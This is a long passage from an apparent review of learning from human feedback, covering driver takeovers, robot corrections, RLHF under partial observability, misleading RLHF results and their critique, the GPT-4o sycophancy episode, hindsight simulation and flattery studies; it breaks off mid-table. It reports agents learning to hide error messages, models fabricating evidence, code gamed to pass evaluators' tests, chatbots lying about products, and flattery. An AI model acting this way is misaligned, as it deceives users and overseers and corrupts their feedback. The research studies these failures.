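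Drivers mostly reacted to things they could see getting closer. They were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. Among 749 safety-critical cases, 43 per cent involved rapid closing, 11 per cent another car cutting in, and 2 per cent a danger sign or other warning. Those shares overstate the role of sudden danger because the researchers selected cases partly for hard braking and narrow margins. Takeovers can still expose errors in what the car detects. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that the car's data had missed, registered late or misrepresented.

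A collection of takeovers can't show how many dangers drivers missed. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) reports that safety drivers, sitting in cars that other people were driving remotely in Las Vegas, took over because of the remote driver's errors 183 times in about 14,292 kilometres, or once every 78 kilometres. That figure includes only the errors the safety drivers acted on.

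Better displays can help people notice more errors. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 people in a driving simulator whose software failed to recognise hazards and gave no warning. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the software had detected, so a pedestrian without a box revealed the failure. Such cues improved drivers' awareness of the situation more than a display of the car's planned path did. They help only if the driver can see the pedestrian, or some clue that one is there, without relying on the display.

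Outside traffic, people may step in for a different reason. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot through three handling tasks. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened. They tended to intervene when progress had stalled or gone backwards over the preceding steps. If this holds more widely, a robot that completes its task but scratches the table may draw fewer corrections than one that harmlessly hesitates. The study did not test that, and eight people is a small sample.

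People's corrections were also often worse than their own demonstrations, so a robot that copied the corrections exactly would learn inferior habits. Teegavarapu and colleagues used the corrections as hints about what to try, while a separate measure of success determined what the robot learned. Their method raised success rates by 10 to 50 per cent over competing methods, but it requires a measure of success that already includes any harm people care about.

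Some researchers use the takeover itself as a training signal. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies learning from an emergency stop that an expert presses when "something bad happens". Its guarantees hold only under certain conditions on when she presses it. If she presses it only for harm she can see, a system can avoid interventions by causing less harm or by causing harm she doesn't see. The record of stops is the same in both cases.

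### Corrections without reasons

An edit shows what changed but not why. A nurse who cut an order from 90 tablets to 30 might have worried about misuse, known that the pharmacy was short of stock, or expected a specialist to change the drug next month. A model trained on the edit could learn to order 30 tablets for everyone. An edit can also improve a message without fixing the problem that prompted it. If a nurse keeps rewriting the agent's clumsy apologies to patients who have waited for an interpreter, the agent will learn to apologize better, but this won't shorten the wait.

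Robots make the problem easy to see, because researchers can list everything a robot is able to learn about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. The robot scores each path by a few features, such as the cup's height above the table, and gives each feature a weight that says how much it adds to the cost. When a person pushes the arm, a standard method updates the weights:

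new weights = old weights − α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, and someone turning the cup upright accidentally pushes it slightly closer to the table. The formula attributes the whole push to height, so the robot learns nothing about the angle and changes its carrying height, which was fine before. The person then has to correct the height as well.

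*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), by Bobu and colleagues, addresses this by having the robot estimate how well its features explain each push. The robot does this by estimating β, which measures a person's consistency in the formulas for human choice. When no weighting of the known features makes sense of a push, the estimate of β is low and the robot barely changes its weights. In a study with 12 participants, this brought the robot's behaviour closer to what people wanted when they were correcting something outside its features, and made no significant difference otherwise. Participants also reported less unwanted learning. The robot still did not learn to keep the cup upright. The paper explains that a single correction is very little data compared with the number of features that might be missing.

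The remedy can also fail without warning. In a test with demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and for one of these the method assigned high confidence to the wrong explanation, that the person was protecting the laptop. Paths that passed close to the laptop revealed the mistake, but more paths that avoided both would have strengthened it.

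These experiments used a few hand-designed features. Modern neural networks learn their own features and might well represent the angle of a cup. Yet Bobu and colleagues expect misunderstandings to be harder to detect in richer models, because a model that can express more explanations will nearly always find one that fits the correction. The model may also lack the facts behind a correction, such as a hospital's phone call to the nurse about a kidney result, and attribute the correction to something in the file instead, such as the patient's age.

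## What does a choice between two answers miss when the rater sees only part of the work?

Choosing the better of two answers is easier than rewriting an AI system's work, so developers who want many judgements often ask raters to choose. The usual method of learning from these choices assumes that the rater knows what each answer contains and what it led to. That assumption is reasonable for two short poems, but much less so when an agent has run commands on a computer for an hour and the rater reads only a log. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users, who can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer without seeing the web pages the model read before writing it.

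### Choosing between appearances

A run is everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and V(s) is the value of run s to the rater. In the standard choice model used in RLHF, she is more likely to pick the better run when the gap in value is bigger or her consistency β is higher. Given enough choices, a developer can work out the difference in value between any two runs, and therefore which behaviour is best.

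Lang and colleagues keep this formula but change what goes into it. The rater sees o, such as a log, instead of the run itself. She has a belief B(s | o), which is the probability she gives to each run that might lie behind o, and she judges o by its average value:

L(o) = Σ B(s | o) × V(s)

L(o) is how good the work looks to her. She then prefers o to another log, o′, with probability

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (L(o) − L(o′))))

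Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model as if the rater had seen everything. The reward model therefore learns to score each run by how good its log looks, so two runs with the same log get the same score. Training on those scores pushes the system towards runs with good-looking logs. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given run always produces the same log and the developer has unlimited comparisons, the optimal behaviour under RLHF is the one that looks best to the rater on average.

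This can happen even when the rater reads every line of the log and weighs it sensibly. The gap between how good the work looks and how good it is would disappear if she knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but then she could estimate its value without reading any logs. Real people are also less consistent than Lang and colleagues' model assumes, so they call the model optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The model covers only what has happened by the time the rater chooses, and *RLHS* (2025) treats people's failure to predict later consequences as a separate problem.

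### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can be wrong about a run in either direction. If its log looks better than the run really was, the overestimation is L − V. If it looks worse, the underestimation is V − L. Averaged over all the runs a system produces, this gives

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to some reference system. A system shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation and its apparent value are both higher than the reference system's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation and its true value are both lower, because it has given up some true value to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but she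 spends the whole hour on last week's work. The adviser learns more about what she did, but she gets less help.

Their Theorem 4.5 compares a truly best system that RLHF would not choose with one that it would choose but that is not truly best. If each run always produces the same log, the chosen system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. The chosen system has a lower true value but a higher apparent value, so by the equation above it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. Deceptive inflation is more overestimation with a higher apparent value, and overjustification is less underestimation with a lower true value.

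*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for language-model agents that developers judge mainly on final outcomes. A worse agent can look best only if the rater's errors favour it over the best agent by at least the difference in their true value.

The theorem doesn't show how often this happens or how much damage it does. The problem doesn't arise if the best system also looks best to the rater. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive, since the definition concerns only what the rater comes to believe and what training rewards. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

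### When does hiding a failure stop paying?

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with a software assistant that can suppress its error messages. The assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, which lets programs use the card for general computation, but this second installation can fail.

The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and the rater deducts a further r points if the agent hid the failure.

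| What happens | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs the drivers and stops | Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA installs successfully | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Drivers installed | −4 − r |

An agent that stops after the drivers leaves the same log as one that hides a failure. Suppose that when the rater sees this log, she thinks there is a probability h that the agent hid a failure. The log then looks to her as if it is worth

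(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h × (5 + r)

An honest error message looks as bad as it is, at −4. Hiding the error pays as long as 1 − h × (5 + r) is greater than −4, so it stops paying when

h > 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. A rater who is 80 per cent sure that the agent is hiding a failure will still, on average, prefer the log with no error message, because there might be no failure behind it, whereas an error message makes the failure certain. If she minds concealment more, r is higher and she needs less suspicion to deter it. The threshold is 50 per cent when r is 5 and 10 per cent when r is 45. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents at many combinations of suspicion and penalty, the agents' behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

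Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and the rater's suspicion is 50 per cent. An agent that always shows its errors averages 3.5 points, and the rater estimates this correctly. An agent that hides them averages 3.0 points, but the rater estimates 4.5, so ordinary RLHF favours hiding errors.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing. Stopping after the drivers is the best plan because it is worth 1 point, while an open attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But if the rater's suspicion is 90 per cent, the rater sees stopping as a likely cover-up and values it at −4.4. Training then favours the open attempt, which will probably fail, because it shows that the agent is hiding nothing. This behaviour is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but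 below one third, ordinary RLHF never trains the agent to stop, however suspicious or trusting the rater is.

In a similar example, an agent is meant to install NumPy, a package for numerical work, but the default log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A rater who sees no mention of NumPy can't tell whether the agent installed it or never tried. If she trusts the agent, it learns to skip the installation and be rated as though it had succeeded; otherwise, it learns to produce a long log that she would prefer not to read. With even odds of success and a 1-point penalty for the long log, the agent's behaviour switches when she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that NumPy was installed without appearing in the log.

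### Can a developer correct for what the rater didn't see?

Part of the trouble is that ordinary RLHF misinterprets the ratings. If a developer knew what the rater believed when she saw each log, he could fit values that explain her choices in the light of those beliefs. But even a perfect model of her beliefs can leave several sets of values that fit equally well. Theorem 5.2 gives all of them. A set of values Ṽ would produce exactly the same choices as the true values V if and only if

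Ṽ = V + V′ + c, where V′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ

Adding the same constant c to every run's value does not affect which behaviour is best. V′ has to meet two conditions. First, it belongs to ker B, which means that it averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs for every log she might see, so it never affects her choices. Second, it belongs to im Γ, which means that it is a sum of rewards for the individual situations a run passes through, as true values are in this model. If only V′ = 0 meets both conditions, the rater's choices give the developer enough information to find the best behaviour. Otherwise, some ambiguity remains that more ratings cannot remove.

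Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the two installation tasks, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief when the log doesn't mention CUDA or NumPy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the rater's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Tries openly | Stops (best) |
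| NumPy | 50% | 90% that it installed quietly | Skips it | Installs it quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that it installed quietly | Installs it with a long log | Installs it quietly (best) |

Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three cases out of four. Ordinary RLHF failed because the ratings were ambiguous, since they determine only the average value of a successful installation with errors suppressed and one without. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, her choices fit the true values of 10 points each, but they fit equally well with 30 points for a success with errors suppressed and −10 for one without. An agent trained on those wrong values would suppress errors every time.

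The same ambiguity was present when CUDA had a 10 per cent chance of success, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result in that case to luck. The NumPy tasks don't have this ambiguity. The rater is unsure whether the agent skipped NumPy or installed it quietly, but the developer can learn the value of skipping it from other logs and use that to calculate the value of a quiet success.

Nobody has exact access to a real rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings leave no ambiguity, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. But a person doesn't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes describing her beliefs through features, which are higher-level facts that matter to her. Its example is a well-known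 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it had grasped it. A developer who knew what they believed could credit their praise to grasping instead of to hovering in front of the ball. In this framework, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough, across everything she sees, to separate the features that can occur together. The paper is theoretical, and its suggestion that large AI models could supply the features is preliminary.

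Li and colleagues take a more direct approach by training a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's whole record and report deception. A fixed verifier checks each report, and the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms one. They prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving, then in every equilibrium of this game the agent is honest and the monitor accurate. The result still holds with some verifier error, as long as the errors are too small to make a false report score better than a true one and the penalty remains large enough. In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion weights, the method outperformed the best alternative by 26.0 per cent at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It also raised the rate of success without deception by up to 39.8 per cent in search and shopping tasks.

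A monitor like this could find a suppressed error message because the agent's commands reveal it, but it could not detect that the patient on metformin has failing kidneys if the agent never had her test results.

### Errors that preferences barely register

Lang and Forré also note that a rater can see all of the work and still be unable to judge it. She might read an entire mathematical proof and be unable to tell whether it is right. They model this in the same way as a missing log, because in both cases her choice depends on what she believes. The remedies differ, though, since expertise or more time might let her find an error in the proof.

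*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which visible errors affect people's ratings. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The crowdworkers saw two texts at a time but scored each separately. The study covered 900 texts and 4,440 annotations.

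Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (changing or misrepresenting information in the request) lowered it much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the texts, so the study could not show whether raters would have penalised it.

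Suppose a refusal lowers an answer's score by 2 points and a factual error lowers it by 0.2. With β at 1, people will choose the better answer over a refusal 88 per cent of the time, but over an answer with the error only 55 per cent of the time. Enough comparisons would still reveal a preference for the accurate answer, so the error is not strictly a blind spot. But in training, a model can make up for the error with any change of style that adds more than 0.2 points.

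A confident tone can make raters miss errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with their own careful checks of a smaller sample. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers who did the checks were also testing their own hypothesis. But it suggests that asking people to look specifically for factual errors won't fully solve the problem, because tone affects what they find.

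Assertiveness and overall quality scores were also strongly correlated, at 0.68. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same quality score. This fits the idea that RLHF makes models more assertive, but it is weak evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged annotations of ableist language by a human and by an AI. Their sentence-by-sentence agreement with the annotations averaged 72.3 per cent for both. Yet 43.9 per cent preferred the AI's annotations overall, 23.4 per cent preferred the human's, and the rest were undecided. The researchers think participants preferred the AI's annotations because their structure and style were clearer. Using style to break a tie is sensible, but a developer who saw only the overall preference might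 conclude that the AI was better at recognising ableist language.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. That is the rate we would expect if each person had a usual favourite in every pair and chose it with a probability of about 80 per cent each time. More ratings would reduce the effect of this noise, but they would not correct a bias, shared by most raters, towards confident answers.

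### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

If raters miss errors in persuasive answers, RLHF could in theory make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this happens by accident in ordinary training.

The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers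 to 250 questions from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments in the same task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, code earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people rely on a few simple tests of their own.

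| Training signal | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Rise in all approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task with both versions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the version trained with RLHF (558 seconds versus 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

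The trained reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. One program passed all the evaluators' tests but failed nearly three-quarters of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers fooled people far less often.

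In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs could explain much of this. They had meant to build on the work, but noticed that after training, the reading model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. They then found that the code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of questions had become unanswerable. The reward models received no passage at all, so they couldn't recognise the right answer. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs.

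Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one setting, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50 per cent.

The rerun gives weaker evidence about the cause. When Chandna and colleagues put the cut passages back while keeping the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but this result suggests that the effect also depended on the older model or its instructions. They lacked the computing power to test these two separately. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, or rerun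 the setting in which false approvals rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent.

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that real raters don't have time to check a long document either, and that popular training software commonly cuts text, though leading laboratories can avoid this. They stand by the word "unintended" because they neither instructed the models to deceive nor rewarded deception directly. Their defence of the reward model is partly convincing, since many people do rate answers without checking the source. Withholding the passage from the model that has to answer the question is harder to defend, and the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning either limit.

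The measurements of the human evaluators are still valid. People with limited time approved many more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they had the passage. People without a time limit supplied the correct answers, so the errors could be found with enough time. Reading the passage alone would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed. The reward model was at a greater disadvantage because, without the passage, it couldn't tell a true argument from an equally plausible false one. The reading experiment is therefore a fair illustration of an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' theory, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The programming result is less compromised because most of the problem descriptions were intact, but it is based on ten students and nobody has rerun it with the limits removed.

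Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems, where the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators.

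## Why do people approve of answers that harm them later?

People usually rate a chatbot's answer after reading it but before living with the consequences. Suppose a patient who feels well asks her clinic's chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. It replies that she knows her own body and that stopping sounds sensible. She is relieved and rates the answer highly. Her rating depends on how she expects stopping to turn out, and she got that expectation from the answer itself. A worse answer can therefore earn a better rating by making her more optimistic.

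Rereading the conversation wouldn't help the patient much, because the harm is a stroke she hasn't had. By contrast, a rater who sees only part of an agent's work could in principle ask for the rest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of users approving of the wrong thing comes from ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people, flattered them or validated their views when they hadn't earned it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

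OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Scores on its standard sets of questions were fine. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the product. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by talking to it said that it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to decide whether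 to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company had changed several things at once. The episode is therefore better evidence that user approval failed to reveal the problem than that it caused the problem. The testers' unease also shows that the problem was visible in the answers. A user who enjoyed an answer but distrusted it could respond only with a single click, which couldn't record both reactions.

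OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to be willing to block a release because of testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, whereas pairwise approval compares two. It comes from a user who chose to give feedback, and it depends partly on things the answer didn't affect, such as her mood or what she asked about. In pairwise approval, these things affect both answers equally, so they cancel out. Both kinds of feedback can reward an answer for raising false hopes, but a high rate of thumbs-up for some type of conversation doesn't show that people would choose that type of answer over another.

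### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* makes the problem of forecasting precise. Let s stand for the facts that determine how things will turn out, such as whether a television has the 8K screen a customer needs. Let U(s) be the total value to her of everything that follows, including the results of her own decisions, with later events counting for somewhat less. Then:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

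hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s)

b(s) is the probability she gives to s after talking to the chatbot, and p(s) is the probability given by a separate model of the world that hasn't been given the chatbot's answer. The chatbot can change either value by changing what she does, but it can also raise the foresight value just by changing what she believes.

The researchers tested this with simulated shops, in which a chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. A customer scored 1 for buying the cheapest product that met her requirement, less for a more expensive one that met it, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet it.

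Suppose none of the three televisions has an 8K screen. If the chatbot admits this, the shopper buys nothing and scores 0. If it claims the cheapest one has 8K, and she is 95 per cent sure this is true, her foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. When the television arrives, she scores −1. Her rating will therefore favour the lie unless she gives it after delivery.

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K screens, while a chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

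Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people be harmed to collect their ratings would be unethical. The researchers therefore proposed hindsight simulation, in which a model of the world predicts what the customer will do and how it will turn out, and the evaluator sees the prediction before giving feedback.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the human evaluator during training. It played a customer who visits two shops and says which one gave better service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these pairwise choices for each type of task, and used 10,000 for training and the rest for validation. To check the simulated judge, they had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with it every time. But ten is a small sample, and a judge that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it on all ten about 6 per cent of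 the time.

In one set of runs, training on immediate feedback raised simulated customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while their true score fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback led to lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but a higher true score, at 0.18.

### Real shoppers and their second thoughts

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, each of whom did one of ten shopping tasks. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

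| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, which would have scored 0. A company comparing the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference and might have picked the worse one.

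Immediate ratings of the first chatbot also did not correlate significantly with people's true scores, whereas immediate ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight did. This makes sense, because customers with accurate information can reasonably predict how a purchase will turn out and rate accordingly, while misled customers will be pleased with good and bad purchases alike.

In this study, real people's ratings confirmed a problem that training on simulated feedback had produced. The study doesn't show how large the effect would be if real people had also supplied the training feedback. Hindsight was also unusually easy, because one fact determined whether a purchase was good and participants learned it within minutes.

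### Where hindsight falls short

Hindsight reveals only the harm that arrives before the evaluator gives her judgement. *RLHS* includes a proof that feedback with enough hindsight comes as close as you like to feedback from someone who has seen everything, but "enough" can be a long time. If each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, the share of the total weight that lies beyond the first N periods after the conversation is:

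share not yet seen = γ^(N + 1)

If the periods are months and γ is 0.9, six months of hindsight leaves 48 per cent of the weight on later months, and two years leaves about 7 per cent. A simulation that stopped after three months would miss a patient's dependence on sleeping tablets if it appeared in the sixth.

The evaluator may also never learn what she missed. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. She bought it and got the racks she wanted, so she had no reason to complain. During training, the simulated customer had found out about the product she bought but not about the others, so training did little to discourage the chatbot from leaving out a cheaper option. The researchers acknowledge this failure. Revealing every product's features would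 solve it in a simulated shop, but in real life we rarely find out how the alternatives would have gone.

Hindsight simulation also depends on its model of the world. The researchers argue that errors in this model give the chatbot no reason to mislead anyone, because its answer can't affect those errors. A smaller, less accurate model still gave a positive true score (0.12 instead of 0.18 in one comparison). But training can exploit an error without anyone being misled. If the model wrongly predicts that a drug is harmless, the chatbot will earn high ratings for recommending it. And if nobody knows about a side effect, the simulation won't include it.

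### Flattery in personal advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister has no simple fact to check the answer against, such as whether a screen is 8K. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people to study what happens when people bring such conflicts to a flattering chatbot.

In the first experiment, 804 people read about a dilemma and imagined being the person at its centre. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and in each case the forum's users had decided that the person was. Each participant read one reply, which either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter them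 or not to.

People who got the flattering version felt 62 per cent more in the right in the first experiment and 25 per cent more in the second. They were also 28 and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the replies about 9 per cent higher in both experiments, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later added an experiment with 801 people and told some of them that a human had written the reply, but this made no significant difference to the effects.

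The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. Much of the harm may fall on that person, such as a sister who never gets an apology, but nobody asks them to rate the chatbot.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers asked people straight after the conversation what they would do, but did not find out whether they apologised. They also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. In the first experiment, the unflattering reply sided with the forum against the person, so the difference between the groups reflects both flattery and criticism.

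*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of flattery from that of the absence of criticism by including a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that the absence of criticism may account for part of what they found.

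### Do people choose flattery when they can compare?

Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned each person in their experiments to a single version of the chatbot, so the higher ratings don't simply reflect who used which version. But someone who sees a flattering answer next to a frank one might notice the flattery and discount it.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation to three unlabelled chatbots, one that flattered, one that stayed neutral and one that questioned their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. If the rest split about evenly between the other two, the standard choice formula predicts that people would choose the flattering chatbot over either of the others alone about 71 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on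 such choices would score flattery higher. The estimate is rough because choosing a chatbot to talk to is not quite the same as choosing the better answer.

People who picked the flattering chatbot tended to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging one were more likely to call its advice objective. So at least some of them seem to have known what they were getting, and picked it because they wanted to feel understood. This is a different problem from the false claim about the television, because telling people how things turned out can correct a mistaken forecast but won't necessarily change what they enjoy.

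The longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with one of the three chatbots in 12 sessions or, as a control group, used no chatbot. The topics involved doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than users of the other two. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family.

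Users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their offline social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think this was because users compared other people with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation led participants to expect that getting someone close to them to understand would take slightly more effort.

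A drop of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The flattering chatbot had no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them, or on their willingness to admit that they might be wrong. Still, if the drop is real, no participant could have reported it in a rating, because that would have required knowing how satisfied they would have been after three weeks with a different chatbot.

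A more recent study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found that adding flattery doesn't always win more approval. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly flattering, one told to be very flattering, and one given only the task. The study first measured how often each version gave accurate answers when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong one. Then 200 people discussed political topics with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on their emails.

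| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other three |
| Default | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering versions |
| Very flattering | 8.7% | No significant difference from the default |

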